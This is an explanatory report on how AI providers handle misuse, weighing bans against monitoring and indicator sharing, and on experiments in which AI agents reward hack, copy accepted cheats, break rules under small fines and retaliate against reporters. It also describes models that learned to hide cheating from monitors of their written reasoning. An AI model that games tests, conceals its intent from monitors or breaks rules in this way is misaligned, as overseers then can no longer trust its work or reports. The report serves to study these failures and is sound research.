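A provider that bans a user stops learning about them. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan the campaign against Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI learned from requests like this about an effort that employed at least hundreds of people, used thousands of fake accounts and targeted dissidents abroad, among others. Investigators then matched several of the claims to posts on public websites. If OpenAI had closed the account after the first request, it would probably have learned much less.

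People who favor monitoring users over banning them can also cite displacement. If a banned user downloads a model instead, the ban protects nobody, and the provider loses its only way to see what the user does.

The argument against leaving accounts open to monitor them is that access itself makes some users more dangerous. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of operations against more than 20 organizations. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. While a provider watches such a group, it also keeps helping it. Monitoring without a ban is even worse for distillation, because the model's answers are exactly what the distiller wants.

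Whether to ban a user or keep watching the account depends on how much harm a ban would prevent. Suppose a user does 100 units of harm a month with a watched account. If there is a 90% chance that the user would carry on after a ban, using a weaker tool that reduces the harm by 30%, the expected harm after a ban is 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 units a month. Leaving the account open then allows 37 more units of harm a month than a ban would, and is worthwhile only if the provider learns enough to prevent more than that. If the user would certainly carry on with a tool that was just as effective, leaving the account open would add no harm.

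The argument for watching is therefore strongest where substitutes are good. It is stronger for propaganda, which many downloadable models can write, than for advanced hacking, where the best open-weight models lag by half a year. Models have also become more useful to hackers. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that the hackers it banned had gained new offensive abilities from its models. Less than a year later, Anthropic described individuals running campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled people.

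Watching suspicious accounts also has practical limits. A provider learns from an account only if somebody examines it, and the users of the stolen API key had about three weeks to use it. Criminals who learn that a provider tolerates suspicious accounts might also be less afraid to use its services. Country blocks make watching harder because people who hide their location to get around them also hide a clue to their identity.

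Providers can restrict a user's access without banning them. OpenAI's model refused to plan the campaign, but the account stayed open and the user came back. A provider could also send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable when it launched in June. Partial access of this kind lets the provider keep monitoring the user while withholding most of what the strongest model would add. It can still give the user some help. In the OpenAI case, the user was asking ChatGPT to edit reports for a campaign of harassment.

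### Sharing indicators among providers

A ban at one company would be harder to evade if other companies knew whom to look for. Providers therefore share indicators (technical traces of an actor, such as internet addresses). Anthropic says it shares them with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and OpenAI's reports describe similar exchanges with industry partners.

There is good evidence that sharing information helps investigators. OpenAI linked A2Z to the later operation on Claude because Anthropic had published details of that operation. In some cases, Anthropic attributed the distillation campaigns with help from partners who had seen the same actors on their own services. OpenAI reports that information it exchanged with Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, led to further action against scammers.

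These are gains in coverage, since more services now watch for the same actor. Diffusion of benefits would require misuse to decline on services that had received no indicators, and no provider has published the counts needed to show this. The closest case is again Stop News, which used far fewer AI images after OpenAI and Meta had published reports on it. But its move into AI-generated video may have been displacement by method.

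Providers that agree to share indicators of misuse could test the effect of sharing by sending a random half of the indicators immediately and the other half a month later, then comparing how long the actors in each group stayed active on the receiving services. If misuse also fell at companies outside the arrangement, that would be evidence that the benefit had spread to them. The delay would give some known offenders more time to operate, so the companies would have to exclude the most dangerous cases from the test.

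Indicators also lose value quickly when the actor can replace an account within hours, and they are useless against someone who has moved to a downloaded model. Wider sharing would make mistakes more harmful too. OpenAI says much of the activity it investigates falls into a gray zone of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A user wrongly suspected by one company could lose access to every major model at once, and would then have the same reason as a criminal to download one.

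## Tests of AI agents when only some of their behavior is watched

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. In an experiment, researchers can usually record everything an agent does, so they can penalize one part of its behavior and still measure the rest. By contrast, no provider can track what a banned user does after downloading a model.

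Many of these tests concern reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, a programming agent might write code that recognizes a particular test and returns the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a developer penalizes signs of cheating in that text, the penalty misses any cheating the model doesn't write about. A fall in openly described cheating could then mean that the model cheats less (suppression) or that it has switched to cheating silently (displacement).

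The parallel with human offenders is limited because the causes can differ. A fraudster who changes provider after a ban knows about the ban and chooses to evade it. Training can produce the same pattern without any such choice. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of tasks. It works honestly in 800, cheats and mentions it in its reasoning in 178, and cheats silently in 22. A penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating cancels the reward for the 178, so training makes attempts like those rarer. The 22 silent cheats still earn the full reward, so training makes them more common, even if the model has no information about a monitor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies training this way, by measuring which pressures make a trait more common. A model might also hide its cheating deliberately, but a rise in silent cheating alone doesn't show that it did.

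*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from a small Google training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

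| Measure | Change during training | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All reward hacks at that stage |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% | Their frequency at the start |

The 61% is a fall in the use of certain terms, not in the number of shortcuts, since an agent may mention its shortcut ten times in one attempt and only once in another. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks that occurred, so even together the two measures don't show whether hacking became more or less common.

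If the total number of hacks stayed the same, silent hacks more than tripled, from about 11 in every 100 to 36, while openly described ones fell from 89 to 64. Silent hacks increased unless the total fell by at least 69%. The third measure suggests that the total rose instead, because features associated with hacks grew by 26%. If hacks grew by the same amount, 100 hacks became 126. About 46 of those were silent, four times as many as before, and openly described hacks fell by only a tenth. But an honest solution can share some of those features, so the 26% is only a rough guide to the number of hacks.

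In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It does not show that the penalty caused more hacking, because training can make hacking more common simply by rewarding it. To test that, a researcher would need to compare the number of hacks in both runs. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

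In 2025, an OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues found a similar problem. A monitor could detect reward hacking by reading programming agents' reasoning. But when the researchers added the monitor's judgments to the training reward and optimized strongly against them, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites that result and a later one in which penalizing only a model's final actions also led to concealment.

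Models often break rules openly when nobody has trained them to keep quiet about it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants at an imaginary company. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it broke. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the government institute's tests of models before release, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

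### Does punishing one agent deter others?

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on how the treatment of one agent's cheating affects other agents. The experiments included 20,111 agents, each a single working session of a model, and about 80% of them used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

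When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted the same cheat in many records and varied what came with it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, but 68% did so when Vaid added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate.

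That is a real deterrent effect, but the line both withdrew the approval and announced a punishment, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Approval clearly matters a great deal, since agents often cited it in their written reasoning as their reason for copying.

Seeing a cheat punished probably still led to more cheating than seeing no cheat. In other experiments with the same model, the share of agents who cheated without having seen a cheat ranged from zero to 44%, and it was higher when the instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The 68% who cheated after seeing a cheat punished is well above that range, although comparisons between experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one.

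Rejecting the cheat from the start did not stop the copying either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents got a method from the record as well as permission, since it contained code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. A provider that publishes a detailed account of how a banned user evaded its controls might similarly teach other people how to evade them. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it spreading.

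Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. When a cheat had no label, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 if a chat message named the faulty test and the rule. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These results cover a narrow range of situations, even though the experiments used many agents. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

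### Why this is not diffusion of benefits

The fall from 96% to 68% was ordinary deterrence, not diffusion of benefits. The audit penalized one agent and others behaved better, but all of Vaid's agents worked under the same rule and the same automatic check, so none was on an unwatched route. In the notation used earlier, the fall belongs to R, not S.

A researcher could test for diffusion by announcing audits for one type of task and leaving another type unaudited. Two groups of agents would then work on the unaudited tasks, one that knew about the audits and a comparison group that did not. Less cheating in the informed group than in the comparison group would be diffusion of benefits, and more would suggest displacement.

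Vaid gave some agents a new problem with an empty record, but these agents had earlier seen a cheat accepted rather than punished. Within a single conversation, 70% of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty, so the harm spread to a new task.

That carry-over seems to depend on what the agent retains from the first task. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent's cheat had been accepted, and 32% cheated if the record was empty. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

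### Comparing AI agents with human offenders

Vaid's audit line tested whether onlookers were deterred. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) also examined how punishment affected the offender. They simulated a town in which AI agents could steal, set fire to buildings and attack one another, and in which a proven report of a crime led to a sanction. In one of their studies, the punished agent committed another crime within one hour of game time after half of the sanctions. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them.

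Research on people finds that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. The simulation partly supported this idea. When a signed record of every action was available, it proved 92% of reports, whereas witnesses alone proved 42%. Four of five paired runs had fewer crimes with the record, but the main offender's behavior did not change.

This is weak evidence that AI agents in general ignore punishment. All the agents used Grok models, and a single agent, whose prompt encouraged it to create conflict, committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study. Punishing an agent doesn't remove the prompt that gives it a motive. In other runs, the system blocked criminal actions before they took effect, which reduced completed crimes to zero, but the agents still made 341 blocked attempts over 18 runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also helped design the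 system they tested, though they preregistered the studies and published their data.

Punishment was no more effective in a group game where each player decides how much to contribute. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding a punishment stage did not raise cooperation among AI agents at any model size tested, although it does among people.

A small fine can even reduce compliance. In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, a regulation required buying from a supplier with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of these cost $2,400 more than the cheapest supplier without one. With no fine mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. Five of the 12 models still complied every time.

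The choice model from the section on economic theory cannot explain the drop, because in that model a penalty never makes breaking a rule more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the behavior of some AI agents to that of parents in a well-known daycare study. When the daycare center introduced a fine for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

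An experiment summarized in *PAVE* (2026) comes closer to showing displacement than any of these. AI agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that had no enforcement. Agents based on reasoning models systematically chose the group without enforcement and exploited it, while those based on GPT-4o joined the group that punished free riders and cooperated. Some agents therefore chose an unwatched option when they had one, but both groups were available from the start, so the experiment can't show how much misconduct would have moved if enforcement had begun later.

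These tests are most useful for showing how policies for people and firms can go wrong. Google's training run shows that a monitored indicator can improve while the conduct behind it persists, and the same selection process can operate among companies. If a regulator fines companies only for the incidents they disclose, those that disclose little have lower costs and may gain market share. Disclosed incidents can then fall even if no company has changed its behavior. Vaid's experiments suggest that publicizing a punished offense can spread the method used, and researchers could test whether this also happens with people.

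The tests can't be used to estimate a displacement rate for people. A fraudster who loses an account has to earn a living some other way, may need money or skill to switch tools, and can go to prison. A penalized agent in Vaid's experiments lost nothing, and a new agent started without any memory of the case. The large samples also don't represent a varied population of offenders, since running one model 84 times measures that model precisely but gives little evidence of how 84 different people, or even 84 different models, would respond.
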